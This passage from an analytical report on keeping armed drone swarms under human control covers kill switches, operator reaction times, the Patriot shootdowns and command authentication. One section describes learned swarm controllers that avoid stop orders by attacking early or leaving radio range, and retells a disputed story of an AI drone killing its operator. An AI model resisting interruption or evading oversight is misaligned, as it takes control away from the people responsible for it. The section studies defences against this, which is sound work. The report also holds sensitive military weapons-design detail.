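Stopping prevents most of the harm when recognition is poor, but almost none when recognition is good, unless the drones can also come down safely. An army could therefore adopt the strictest rule on lost links and still protect few people because it had not considered the fuse. The 3.0 in the second column is optimistic, since it holds only if the drones can still compare their classifications, and the jamming that cuts off the operator may also cut the links between drones.

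### When each design is defensible

Letting a swarm continue after it loses its link to the operator is easiest to defend where almost everything it could hit is a lawful target, as when it attacks a group of warships far from other shipping. It may also be defensible on a very short mission over ground that the military has watched until launch. In both cases, tight, fixed limits control what the swarm can attack, and the military accepts in advance every attack those limits allow.

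On a road with 24 civilian vehicles for every military one, that acceptance is hard to justify, because new information is likely to arrive during the mission and can reach the swarm only through a link. An expiring permission is better here, and its length can depend on how much harm a lapse would do. A swarm hunting lorries can lose a few minutes without much harm. If soldiers are about to be overrun and depend on the swarm, a five-minute permission may be reasonable, even though it would allow six or seven attacks that nobody could stop.

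A stop order alone is defensible only where losing the link is very unlikely, for instance when the drones stay close to an operator who can see them. In most cases an army would do better to combine it with fixed limits and an expiring permission. Fixed limits cap the worst case, an expiring permission shortens it, and a stop order lets the operator halt a mistake while the link still works.

### A stop that bypasses the flight software

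The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can end its attacks even when the weapon has failed. A weapon whose stop order runs through its flight software can't meet that definition if that software fails. A frozen program doesn't carry out instructions, and in the Golden Horde test the bombs' joint decision never reached their navigation systems.

*Design and Implementation of a Wireless Kill-Switch System* (Marshall and Everson, 2019) describes a stop that avoids this weakness. The US Army Research Laboratory developed it for testing several drones at once. The laboratory's safety rules required a separate operator and observer for each drone, which becomes impractical as the number of drones grows. Several drones failing together could also overwhelm the test team.

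Each drone carries a separate unit with its own radio, processor and battery. The unit controls a relay, an electronic switch on the power supply to the drone's flight controller. On the ground, one operator has a box with numbered switches, each of which cuts the power to one of up to eight drones. Another switch cuts the power to all of them, which is useful if the operator can't tell which drone is misbehaving, and a third kind restores it. Lights show which units are in contact and which have confirmed that the power is cut.

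The box polls the units about seven times a second. If a unit misses 15 requests in a row, which takes a little over two seconds, its light goes out. When the operator flips a kill switch, the unit opens the relay that powers the flight controller, and the drone crashes. The flight software isn't involved, so it can't prevent this.

In a bench test, all eight units responded within a fraction of a second. Some confirmations appeared late because the radios couldn't handle so many replies at once, so an operator might believe a drone was still active after it had stopped. Outdoors, Marshall and Everson tried the switch on a drone standing on the ground with its rotors turning. The flight controller lost power almost at once, but the rotors spun for another 2.5 seconds because the motor controllers had a separate supply. In another test, they drove a unit 664 metres away. The link dropped out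 several times, for no more than a few seconds each time, until they adjusted the antenna. They had not yet tested the switch on a drone in flight.

If the kill switch's separate unit loses its battery or radio link, the drone keeps flying. Marshall and Everson chose this so that a faulty part wouldn't bring down a healthy drone. If losing the link had stopped the drone immediately, each brief drop-out in the field test could have caused a crash. The kill switch is an independent way to carry out a stop order, but jamming would still defeat it, as it would any other stop order.

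Stopping a drone is also much easier on a test range. The laboratory flies in restricted airspace at Aberdeen Proving Ground, where it would rather crash a drone than let it fly away. Over the invented search area, the same switch would drop 27 live warheads on whatever was below, and a drone already diving at a bus would keep falling towards it. The range also has no enemy to forge messages, which are one byte long and leave no room for authentication.

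Marshall and Everson recommend developing a "soft kill" that lets the drone land under control. This needs a working flight controller, but the separate unit was added so that the override would not depend on one. On a weapon, the separate unit could first disable the warhead and let the flight software land the drone, then cut the power only if the drone failed to come down.

### How a stop order reaches every drone

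In the Army's system, every drone receives the order directly from the ground. Suppose the invented swarm works the same way and each of its 27 armed drones has a 90 per cent chance of receiving any one transmission. On average, 2.7 drones would miss it, and the chance that all would receive it is only 6 per cent. With three transmissions, the chance that every drone receives at least one rises to 97 per cent if the losses are independent, but three drones behind the same hill may miss all three transmissions.

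Relaying helps the stop order reach drones that a hill cuts off from the operator's radio. Each drone that receives the order passes it on to its neighbours, which pass it on in turn. The Army's radios could have done this, but Marshall and Everson left it for later work. If a drone cuts its own power or lands before forwarding the order, it breaks the chain and leaves the drones further along armed. Each drone therefore has to forward the order before it stops, or have a separate radio that keeps working afterwards.

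A drone that misses the stop order carries on. Many swarms also reassign the tasks of lost members, so if 24 neighbours suddenly go quiet because they have stopped, the drone may treat them as lost and take over the best of their targets. The operator will have prevented most of the attacks, but the three that remain may be on the targets that prompted the stop order. Drones need a way to distinguish "stopped" from "lost", and the simplest is for a stopped drone to withdraw its targets from the shared list when it forwards the order.

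An expiring permission limits the damage here too, because a drone that misses the stop order still stops within a minute after the renewals end. A stop has to outrank a renewal. Otherwise, a renewal that the operator sent ten seconds before the stop, but that was delayed by a roundabout route, could rearm a drone that had just stopped.

### Software that learns to avoid a stop

Some AI researchers worry that the swarm's software, and not only its radios and switches, might interfere with a stop order. Suppose engineers train the swarm's controller in simulation, reward it for each vehicle destroyed, and interrupt some missions with a stop order. Each interruption reduces the reward the software earns, so it may learn to attack faster, before an order can arrive, or to fly low behind hills where the signal is weak. It could learn this without any wish to survive, because training strengthens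 whatever behaviour earned more reward.

Colijn and Podar call this the "stop button problem". They illustrate it with an invented scenario and give no real case. An autonomous unit has orders to "defend at all costs". When the situation calms down, its commanders try to recall it, but it disregards the recall because obeying would conflict with its objective.

In the most famous supposed case, a US Air Force official said that an AI drone in a simulated test had killed its operator, who kept forbidding it to attack targets that earned it reward. After wide press coverage, the Air Force denied that the test had taken place. Kayser and Pletsch, who retell the story, say that what matters is that it could have happened. That is a fair reason to look for the problem, but it doesn't show how likely the problem is.

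There seems to be no documented case of a fielded weapon whose software resisted a stop order. This is only mildly reassuring, because there also seems to be no systematic survey, and armies have little reason to publish such a failure. Some of the most autonomous drones in use, such as the Molniya that hit Zaporizhzhia, also have no antenna to receive orders.

One proposed remedy is safe interruptibility, which Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong set out in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). The software should learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it, so that it has nothing to gain from avoiding an interruption. Some training methods already come close, including Q-learning, a common one. It rates an action by the best result that could follow, whatever actually happened next, so an interruption need not lower the rating of the action before it. The paper's proofs cover simple, idealised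 settings. In a swarm, stopping one drone also changes what its neighbours experience, and they might learn to avoid places where they tend to lose partners.

Another idea is to credit the software, when it is stopped, with the reward it could have expected from continuing. This would make it indifferent to being stopped, but in *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues found that such software also has no reason to keep the stop working.

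For a weapon, the separate kill switch is a more practical protection because the learned controller has no access to the relay. The switch can't help if the controller has learned to fly out of radio range, but an expiring permission can, because a drone that stays out of range loses its authority to attack. Hardware outside the learned software must enforce the expiry. Testers can also check for this kind of avoidance by training one copy of the software with interruptions and another without, then flying both on the same simulated missions. If the copy trained with interruptions attacks earlier or spends more time out of contact, it has learned to avoid the stop.

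## Checking that the operator can act in time

A working stop order does not prevent harm if the operator sends it too late. The operator first has to notice that something is wrong, understand what the swarm is doing and decide how to respond. Each of these steps can take longer with a swarm. Scharre attributes the delay between a failure and its correction to slow communications and to the time a person needs to understand the problem and choose a remedy.

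### Where the time goes

Noticing a problem takes the operator longer because one person can't watch 40 drones at once. Suppose the operator in the invented example looks at each drone's camera feed for three seconds in turn, so a full round takes two minutes. If a drone flies at a bus for 12 seconds before it hits, the operator has roughly one chance in ten of looking at the right feed in time. An automatic alarm would help with a drone that strays outside the search area, but not with the bus if the alarm relies on the same software that mistook the bus for a troop carrier.

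Changes in swarm size add to the difficulty. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between four and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewers had to name its colour. They were less accurate when a clip had eight or 12 more drones than the one before than when the number stayed the same. A decrease of two drones hardly changed their accuracy. Some viewers said a smaller swarm was a relief, but they tended to rate the task as at least as demanding as when the previous clip had the same number of drones.

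An armed swarm could change in both ways. It loses one drone with every attack, and 20 drones may reappear on the screen at once when jamming lifts. The experiment is only indirect evidence, because the viewers were online recruits with nothing at stake. Hunt and colleagues also point out that software could often report a vanished drone automatically.

The operator will find it harder to work out what has gone wrong when the cause lies in how the drones coordinate. A drone that turns sharply may be avoiding gunfire, following a neighbouring drone or chasing a bus, and the operator may not be able to tell which from its camera. If it is acting on another drone's false report, the operator has to trace that report to its source.

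The operator then has to decide whether to stop one drone, stop all of them or redirect the group. Soldiers may be relying on the other 39 drones, and the operator may need a superior's permission to ground them. The order takes longer to arrive if drones have to relay it or miss the first transmission, and a drone in its final dive may be unable to carry it out.

Suppose the operator takes 45 seconds to notice and understand a wrong attack and 30 seconds to decide on a stop order, which then takes 15 seconds to reach every drone. The total delay is 90 seconds, enough for two more attacks at the swarm's average pace of one every 45 seconds. But if the swarm has planned ten attacks within 20 seconds, the last one ends 55 seconds before the order leaves the ground station.

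| Pace of attacks | Attacks before a stop that takes 90 seconds | Attacks before a stop that takes 45 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One every 45 seconds | 2 | 1 |
| One every 10 seconds | 9 | 4 |
| Ten within 20 seconds | 10 | 10 |

Better training or a clearer screen might halve the time the operator takes, but neither would prevent any of the ten attacks in the last row. Wrong attacks may well come in such bursts, because drones that copy a neighbour's error are likely to do so soon after it. An assessor who uses the average pace of attacks will therefore overestimate how many the operator can prevent.

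### The Patriot shootdowns

The best-documented failures in human supervision of an automated weapon happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

On 22 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent a signal requesting identification and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault its crew didn't know about. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The British inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

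Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that a person could take a second look before anything fired. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how this safeguard led to the second shootdown. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired by itself. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

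The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide but accepted the software's classification. The officer in the F/A-18 case did intervene, but his order had an effect he didn't expect because he had forgotten, or never knew, which mode the batteries were in. A swarm's operator could make the same mistake with a button that resumes the search in one mode and resumes attacks in another.

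### Why the crews trusted the system

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, blames automation bias, which he defines as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. People with this bias monitor the machine less carefully and tend to follow its recommendations. The Army asked Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, to investigate after a general complained about the crews' "absolute trust in automation".

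That trust came largely from the Army. The British inquiry found that the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Operational tests had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but Hawley found that this information never reached the training courses. The courses had also concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills operators needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

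The crews' experience in the war also gave them little reason to doubt the software. Nine of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units were against real ballistic missiles.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called the missile defence a substantial success but identified three shortfalls behind the shootdowns. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly. Air-defence units shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks and was poorly suited to a war in which friendly aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties and only nine enemy missiles needed engaging. With so many friendly flights, even very rare errors could produce a shootdown. The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays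 and training.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked the wider air picture that might have contradicted the symbol, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the US investigation found no negligence. Telling the crew to be more sceptical would have achieved little without an independent source of information. A swarm's operator also needs an independent source, such as scout-drone images that the attack software hasn't already labelled.

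Patriot has a radar, a control station and launchers, whereas a swarm is a group of machines that divide targets among themselves. Patriot crews were protecting themselves and others from missiles, which pushes people to fire, while a swarm's operator may be safely behind the front. But both jobs involve supervising software that classifies targets faster than a person can check them, and stepping in on the rare occasions when it is wrong. The general who called in Hawley described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A 30-minute swarm mission is less tedious, but after 50 uneventful missions an operator may trust the swarm as much as a Patriot crew trusts its system.

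### One person and a hundred vehicles

The most encouraging evidence comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. It tested swarms of small drones and ground robots at US Army training sites built to look like towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their paper's title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

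Their results come from the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. One commander at a time wore a virtual-reality headset and chose tactics, such as surveying a building, from a menu. A central program could then pick suitable vehicles nearby. In an account from Oregon State University, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments. On the main days of data collection, the commander had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes another OFFSET system, built for one operator to command more than 150 vehicles.

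Every five seconds, software estimated the commander's workload from the noise level and sensor readings of heart rate, breathing, posture and voice. It classified 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates as overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. Adams and colleagues also say that workload crossed the overload threshold frequently, so the half-hour probably consisted of many short spells. If those spells come when something goes wrong, the low overall share is not reassuring, because the operator in the invented example has only 90 seconds to act.

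The workload measurements lack the data an assessor most needs. The commanders couldn't wear an eye tracker under the headset, so Adams and colleagues took visual workload from an existing model instead of measuring it. The noise meter also failed repeatedly, so they estimated most of its readings.

The two commanders were not typical soldiers either. Both had helped to develop the system and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. Other people changed batteries, acted as safety spotters in the field and relayed radio messages.

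The vehicles also carried no weapons. Printed tags stood for hostile fighters, civilians and explosives, and vehicles "neutralised" a target over Bluetooth. Software looked up each tag's number in a table, so it was unlikely to mistake a bus for a troop carrier. A wrong decision lost points in an exercise and could not kill anyone, which makes it easier to decide quickly.

The trials are good evidence that one expert can direct a hundred vehicles through a complicated mission, but they don't show how fast an ordinary soldier would spot the one vehicle that had picked the wrong target. A workload score doesn't show this either, since an operator who trusts the swarm completely may have a very light workload.

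### When an early order makes things worse

An operator who reacts quickly may still do harm by giving a new order too soon. A swarm needs time to settle after a command, because each drone has to adjust to neighbours that are also adjusting. Leaving the swarm alone for a while can therefore produce a better result than correcting it at once, an effect researchers call "neglect benevolence".

Phillip Walker and colleagues introduced neglect benevolence, the benefit of letting a swarm stabilise before giving it another command, in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (2012). People guided a simulated swarm through a foraging task despite a communication delay. Successful operators found different ways to use neglect benevolence, and a display that predicted the swarm's movement reduced the harm done by the delay.

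Sasanka Nagavalli and colleagues later tested the timing directly in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (2015). They asked people to switch a simulated swarm from one formation to another while it was still moving into the first. The aim was to complete the second formation as early as possible, and sometimes waiting before switching was faster. With practice, people came close to the best timing, and they did better when the display showed how far the robots were from agreement.

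In the invented example, a second order sent too soon could split the swarm. The operator orders the swarm north, away from a village, and ten seconds later orders it west. Half the drones have already turned north, and the rest turn west before they have finished the first manoeuvre. The two halves lose radio contact, each treats the other as lost, and both take over the same targets. If the operator has to let the swarm settle for 60 seconds before correcting it, the intervention takes 150 seconds instead of 90, which is long enough for three attacks at the average pace.

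Swarms sometimes respond better if the operator waits before giving a new order, an effect called neglect benevolence. This is a reason to be careful with orders to redirect a swarm, but a poor reason to delay a stop order, provided that each drone can hold off new attacks without consulting its neighbours. Landing and flying home need coordination, because drones that stop or turn at different moments can collide. The stop order should therefore withdraw the authority to attack at once and leave the movement for a slower, separate step.

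### Whether to rely on the operator at all

Some people would conclude from Patriot that, if supervisors fail this often, limits set before launch protect civilians better. They could cite Hawley, who calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" and says that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, such as the power to override a machine, from indirect control, which relies on trust in how the machine will perform. It quotes an American delegation's argument that an operator who only presses a button "reflexively" exercises little judgement, and that automation can itself put human judgement into effect.

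For fast failures this is right. Nobody can interrupt ten attacks in 20 seconds, so only something decided beforehand can contain them.

But people also make mistakes when they set limits. The rules that classified the Tornado as a missile were fixed in advance. They were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the British inquiry said that they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew then failed to catch someone else's error. Limits set before launch also can't account for buses that arrive afterwards. A commander with a legal duty to cancel an attack needs a way to do so.

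The record of supervisors is also skewed towards failures, because a shootdown leads to an inquiry while a crew that correctly holds its fire may leave no public trace. At Camp Blanding, human commanders did refuse to approve the white pickups as targets. Their job was easier than the Patriot crews' because the drones waited for their approval and no enemy was attacking them, which supports giving operators time.

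Requiring approval can also prevent a weapon from responding in time. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to obtain it, and Hawley says the decision in effect removed Patriot from combat.

It is better to use preset limits for failures that happen faster than the operator can respond, and to rely on the operator only for slower ones. The army can also slow the swarm down. If the software leaves at least 30 seconds between attacks, a sequence of ten takes at least four and a half minutes instead of 20 seconds. A stop order that takes effect 90 seconds after the first attack would then prevent at least six of them. The drawback is that a military column has time to scatter. The army also has to make the spacing work under jamming, for instance by giving each drone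 its own time slot before launch.

### What counts as proof

A reviewer should first check how long it takes from the start of an error until the last drone has stopped. Testers have to measure this with the full number of drones, a partly jammed link and soldiers who did not help build the system. The slowest results matter more than the average, and the reviewer should compare them with the fastest burst of attacks the software allows.

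During a test, operators must not know when an error is coming. In an extract that Hawley reproduces, the Defense Science Board recommended training Patriot crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Tests need such surprises too, after enough uneventful missions for operators to start trusting the system. Hawley reports that in later tests, Patriot operators still made errors like those of 2003 when events departed from the script.

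Showing that operators can intervene in time takes many hours of testing. By the rule of three, testers need 60 surprises without a late or missed intervention to show that operators fail less than 5 per cent of the time. If one mission in ten contains a surprise, that takes 600 half-hour missions, or 300 hours. A simulator could provide most of those hours, but testers would have to spread them over many operators, because 60 successes by one gifted person are weak evidence of how others would perform.

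The tests also have to include correct attacks that look suspicious. An operator who stopped the swarm whenever in doubt would catch all 60 errors, but would also halt so many correct attacks that the army would soon tell its operators to stop the swarm less often. The reviewer should therefore ask how often operators let a wrong attack proceed and how often they halt a correct one. If operators accept 98 per cent of the software's correct choices and 97 per cent of its wrong ones, their approval adds almost no protection.

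Finally, in each of the swarm's modes, testers should ask operators what every button will do, then press it to check the answer. The officer who ordered the launchers to ready would have failed this test on a training range, where the mistake would only have led to more training.

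## Making the override impossible for an enemy to forge

An operator who sends the right command in time can still lose control of the swarm if the enemy can also send it orders. A radio receiver picks up any signal on its frequency, so each drone has to tell from the message itself whether the operator sent it.

### What a forged order is worth to the enemy

A forged stop command gives the enemy much the same result as jamming a swarm whose permission expires, but it may take only one short transmission instead of minutes of jamming. The enemy could also save the command for the moment when soldiers most depend on the swarm.

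An enemy would probably try hardest to forge the order that redirects a swarm, because it could turn the swarm back on the troops who launched it, which jamming can't do. In the invented example, the enemy could send up to 40 warheads at those troops.

An enemy who forges a command to lift the swarm's limits can't choose its targets, but the swarm might waste its attacks on civilian lorries or cause a massacre for which the world would blame the army that launched it. The operator might also notice this forgery later than any other, because the drones would keep searching normally until the first wrong attack.

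A drone that checks its orders can accept a forgery or reject a genuine order. With a stop order, rejecting a genuine one is usually worse, because people may die while the drones carry on. The stop order should therefore be short, the ground station should repeat it, and each drone should obey after receiving one valid copy. With an order to redirect the swarm, accepting a forgery is worse, so the drones can wait for a second message that confirms it. The safest way to protect the drones' limits is to include no command that lifts them in flight. An enemy then can't lift them with a forged message, but a commander can't lift them either, even for a good reason.

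### How a drone recognises a genuine order

The simplest check would be a password that the operator sends with every order, but an enemy who intercepts the password could attach it to a different order.

A better method uses a secret key, a long random number that the ground station and the drone share and never transmit. The station feeds the key and the order into a published formula, which produces a short number called a tag, and sends the tag with the order. The drone runs the same formula on the key and the order it receives, then compares the result with the tag. If the enemy has changed "north" to "south", the two don't match. With a good formula, an enemy who has recorded earlier messages can't feasibly work out the key or the tag for a new order.

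The enemy can still try to guess the tag. A 48-bit tag has 2⁴⁸ possible values, so each guess has one chance in about 280 trillion of being right. If the enemy sent 1,000 guesses a second for the whole 30-minute mission, the chance that any would work would be about one in 156 million. With a 16-bit tag, which saves only four bytes, about 27 of those guesses would succeed.

Authentication is different from encryption, which hides what a message contains. In 2009 American officials acknowledged that militants in Iraq had watched unencrypted video from US drones, but there was no evidence that the militants had taken control of any. Conversely, some kinds of encryption let an attacker alter a message they can't read. If a manufacturer says only that a link is encrypted, an assessor still doesn't know whether the drones would detect a forged order.

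### Old orders with valid tags

An enemy who records a genuine order can send it again without the key, because its authentication tag is still correct. Suppose the operator sends the swarm to a crossroads on Monday, and by Tuesday the army's own troops hold it. The enemy could then replay Monday's order to send the swarm against those troops.

The usual defence is to number the orders. Each drone stores the highest number it has accepted and ignores any order with a lower one. The tag covers the number, so the enemy can't change it. Numbering also prevents relayed messages that arrive late from overriding newer orders. For example, a drone that has accepted stop order 12 ignores renewal 11, however late it arrives.

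A drone can't tell from an order's number how old the order is. If jamming keeps order 12 from a drone and the enemy transmits a recording of it ten minutes later, the number is still new to that drone. An order to redirect the swarm should therefore carry its sending time, as a renewal does, and expire after a few seconds. The drones can keep time without satellites, because a quartz clock set by the crew before launch, with an error of 20 parts per million, drifts by less than 0.04 seconds in 30 minutes. A late order to stop usually does less harm than a late order to redirect, so drones can accept a stop order of any age as long as its number is new.

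### Encrypted commands on American missile ranges

Missile ranges have used radio overrides for decades. When a test missile or drone veers off course, a safety officer sends a command that destroys it or otherwise ends its flight. Older receivers recognise a sequence of tones and lock on to the strongest signal, so ranges have relied on powerful transmitters to overcome interference. On a battlefield, an enemy may be closer to the drones than the operator is, and so have the stronger signal.

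In *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)*, NASA project manager Tow (2011) describes the older flight termination systems as "secure but not encrypted". He says the encrypted replacement came about partly because a Global Hawk surveillance drone was inadvertently terminated in March 1999 and a Strategic Target System vehicle in November 2001.

The Range Commanders Council, which writes common standards for US test ranges, explains the reasoning behind the new design in *Enhanced Flight Termination System Study Phase I* (2002). The encryption is there to prove who sent the command. Since "an exploding missile is not a subtle event", hiding the command would be pointless.

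The proposed message has 64 bits. Forty of them identify the range, the transmitter and the vehicle, and their correct values are set in the receiver in advance. The other 24 carry the message number, the command and a few other details. The ground station encrypts the whole block with the Triple DES cipher. An error in even one encrypted bit scrambles the entire block, so a forgery decrypts to effectively random values and has one chance in 1.1 trillion of producing the right 40 bits. If a missile will cross eight ranges and its receiver accepts the identity of any of them, a forgery is eight times as likely to succeed.

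Numbering the commands also made testing easier. Crews using the older secure system never transmitted the real arming and destruction codes before launch, but with the new one they can test the actual commands over the air, because a recorded command won't work once the number has changed. For the same reason, an army could test its swarm's real stop order before every mission.

In the 2002 plan, the transmitter restarts its numbering at each mission, and the National Security Agency (NSA) considered it acceptable to use one key for several missions. Copying both rules would be dangerous, because a drone that flew again with the same key might accept recordings from its previous flight. An army should therefore change the key whenever the numbering restarts.

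The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) sets the current rules for flight termination on test ranges. An enhanced receiver may terminate a flight only after a separate arming command, and it must not produce any output without a valid command. The two-step rule applies to termination because that is the dangerous order on a range. An armed swarm should apply it to orders to redirect the drones, but not to stop orders, which a second step would only delay.

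An encrypted override can still be fast. In the 2002 survey, Cape Canaveral's older secure mode for uncrewed vehicles took 1.06 seconds from the button press to the receiver's response, compared with 0.26 seconds in the ordinary mode. Under the 2025 standard, an enhanced receiver should act within 0.001 seconds of receiving a complete message, which nominally lasts 0.02 seconds. The receiver therefore need not cause a noticeable delay, although the 2025 figures exclude the ground network.

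Tow reports about 80 operations without a failure of the encrypted system, half of them in flight. By the rule of three, 40 flights without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 7.5 per cent. The record is evidence only of reliability, since nobody reports an enemy trying to forge a command during those flights. The case for resistance to forgery rests on the cipher, Triple DES, which is now old. The American standards institute NIST stopped approving it for encrypting new data after 2023, although Honeywell's *EFTR80-1* product page advertises a Triple DES receiver for missiles and drones. A new weapon should use a newer cipher such as AES, which the 2002 study already described as well suited to the job.

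The ranges can also keep receivers that contain a current key in a controlled place while the key is in use, as the study requires. An army at war cannot do this, because an armed swarm scatters its receivers over enemy territory.

### When the enemy captures a drone

If all 40 drones in the invented example share one key, an enemy who extracts it from one drone can command the other 39. As *Timed Efficient Stream Loss-Tolerant Authentication (TESLA)* (Perrig, Song and colleagues, 2005) explains, any machine that can check an order with a shared key can also create one, because it checks the order's tag by computing the tag itself.

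Suppose each drone has a 1 per cent chance of coming down in a condition that lets the enemy read its key. The chance that this happens to at least one of 40 drones is 33 per cent. If the army uses the same key for five missions, the chance rises to 87 per cent. The enemy would probably need longer than 30 minutes to extract the key, so a new key for every mission removes much of the danger. Some danger remains because an enemy with practice and good equipment may get faster.

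The drones that failed to explode in Zaporizhzhia, whose computers held unencrypted code and images, show how much a wreck can reveal.

A note on drone swarms from the Hoover Institution proposes quantum key distribution, which uses quantum states to deliver keys and detect interference in transit. In the version it describes, every machine in the chain receives the same key. That would protect the key during delivery, but an enemy who captured one drone could still extract the key that all the machines share. For a 30-minute mission, a crew can instead load the keys by cable before launch.

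### Separate keys and signatures

The most direct remedy is to give each drone its own key. An enemy who captures a drone can then command only that one. But the ground station has to send every group order 40 times, once with each drone's tag, so some drones stop before others. The station also holds all 40 keys, which makes it a more valuable target.

Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The private key stays on the ground and signs orders. Every drone carries the public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. One signed order therefore works for the whole swarm, and taking a drone apart doesn't help the enemy forge an order. A drone that relays the order can also check it before passing it on.

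Perrig and colleagues objected in 2005 that signatures require too much computing. They said methods based on shared keys were 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient, and thought that signing every message would need powerful workstations. The objection matters less for a swarm today, because a drone that recognises vehicles in live video can easily check the occasional order. The enemy could still occupy the processor with a flood of false signatures. A separate chip for checking orders would at least stop the flood from slowing the flight software.

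The size of signatures is a more lasting drawback. A common modern signature takes 64 bytes, compared with six for a 48-bit tag, and a longer message is more likely to suffer an error on a bad link. Signatures may also have to become larger. Hoover warns that large quantum computers could break much of today's encryption, and they would threaten common signatures too. The smallest signature in NIST's main quantum-resistant standard takes 2,420 bytes.

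### Publishing the key afterwards

Perrig and colleagues' TESLA method achieves a similar result with short tags by delaying the release of keys. The ground station uses a new key in each interval, for example every second, and publishes it a few seconds later. A drone stores an incoming order, waits for the key and then checks the tag. By then the enemy knows the key too, but the drone rejects any order that arrives after the station could have published its key. A captured drone contains only keys that can no longer be used to forge orders.

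The drone also has to know that a published key is genuine. The station therefore creates the keys in reverse order. It picks the last one at random and obtains each earlier key from the next:

Kᵢ = F(Kᵢ₊₁)

F is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. A drone that carried K₀ from launch can verify K₅ by applying F five times and checking that the result is K₀, but it can't work out K₆. If jamming blocks the announcements of K₃ and K₄, the drone can calculate both from K₅, so the method tolerates lost messages well.

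Delays cause problems for this scheme. If each interval lasts a second and the station publishes each key three intervals later, a drone waits two to three seconds before it can confirm an order. At a rate of ten attacks in 20 seconds, one or at most two more attacks can happen during that wait. If a relay delays a genuine order for longer than the wait, the drone has to discard it. If jamming starts just after an order arrives, the drone can't confirm the order until a key gets through. The drone's clock must also roughly agree with the station's, because a drone with a slow clock could treat a published key as still secret.

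Perrig and colleagues allow a receiver to act on an unconfirmed message if it can later undo the effect. A stop order fits this exception well because the drone can hold its fire at once and resume if the key shows that the order was false. It can't undo an attack, so an order to redirect must wait for confirmation. But an enemy without a key could keep the swarm idle by sending a stream of false stops, which again has nearly the same effect as jamming.

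### Erasing the key

A drone can also erase its keys when a sensor detects a crash or an opened case. But a drone that hits the ground without exploding may have no power left to run the erasing program, and these drones are the most worth capturing. It is safer to keep the keys in memory that loses its contents when the power fails.

Both designs can erase a key by mistake after a hard jolt or a brief power cut. The drone would then be armed and unable to recognise a stop order, so losing the key must also end its authority to attack. Erasure is a useful second barrier but shouldn't be the only one. The Range Commanders Council study says it may be possible to design receivers whose keys nobody can extract, but that the NSA treats this as "a risk management issue".

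### Comparing the costs

The table assumes a ten-byte order, a one in 1,000 chance that each bit arrives wrong, and no error correction. The transmission times are for a link that carries 2,800 bits per second, the rate Brigham Young University researchers used when simulating termination links for the 2002 study.

| Method | Data needed to reach 40 drones | Transmission time | Chance that one copy reaches a drone intact | What a captured drone gives the enemy |
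|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared key | 16 bytes | 0.05 seconds | 88% | Command of every drone |
| A key for each drone | 640 bytes | 1.8 seconds | 88% | Command of that drone |
| Delayed disclosure | 32 bytes | 0.1 seconds, then a wait for the key | 77% | No usable key |
| Common signature | 74 bytes | 0.2 seconds | 55% | No signing key |
| Quantum-resistant signature | 2,430 bytes | 7 seconds | Almost none | No signing key |

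Common signatures look like the best choice for the invented swarm. Sending a signed order three times takes about 0.6 seconds and, if errors are independent, raises the chance of receiving it from 55 to 91 per cent. Error correction would raise it further, and the quantum-resistant signature would be unworkable on such a link without it.

For drones that only a very weak signal can reach, an army could add a second stop order that uses one shared key and a short tag. An enemy who captured that key could stop the swarm but not redirect it. Whether the army should accept this risk depends on how much harm a stop would do, as does the length of an expiring permission.

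### What a valid order doesn't prove

Authentication can't get a message through jamming. The Range Commanders Council study says plainly that encryption does nothing against interference, whether deliberate or accidental.

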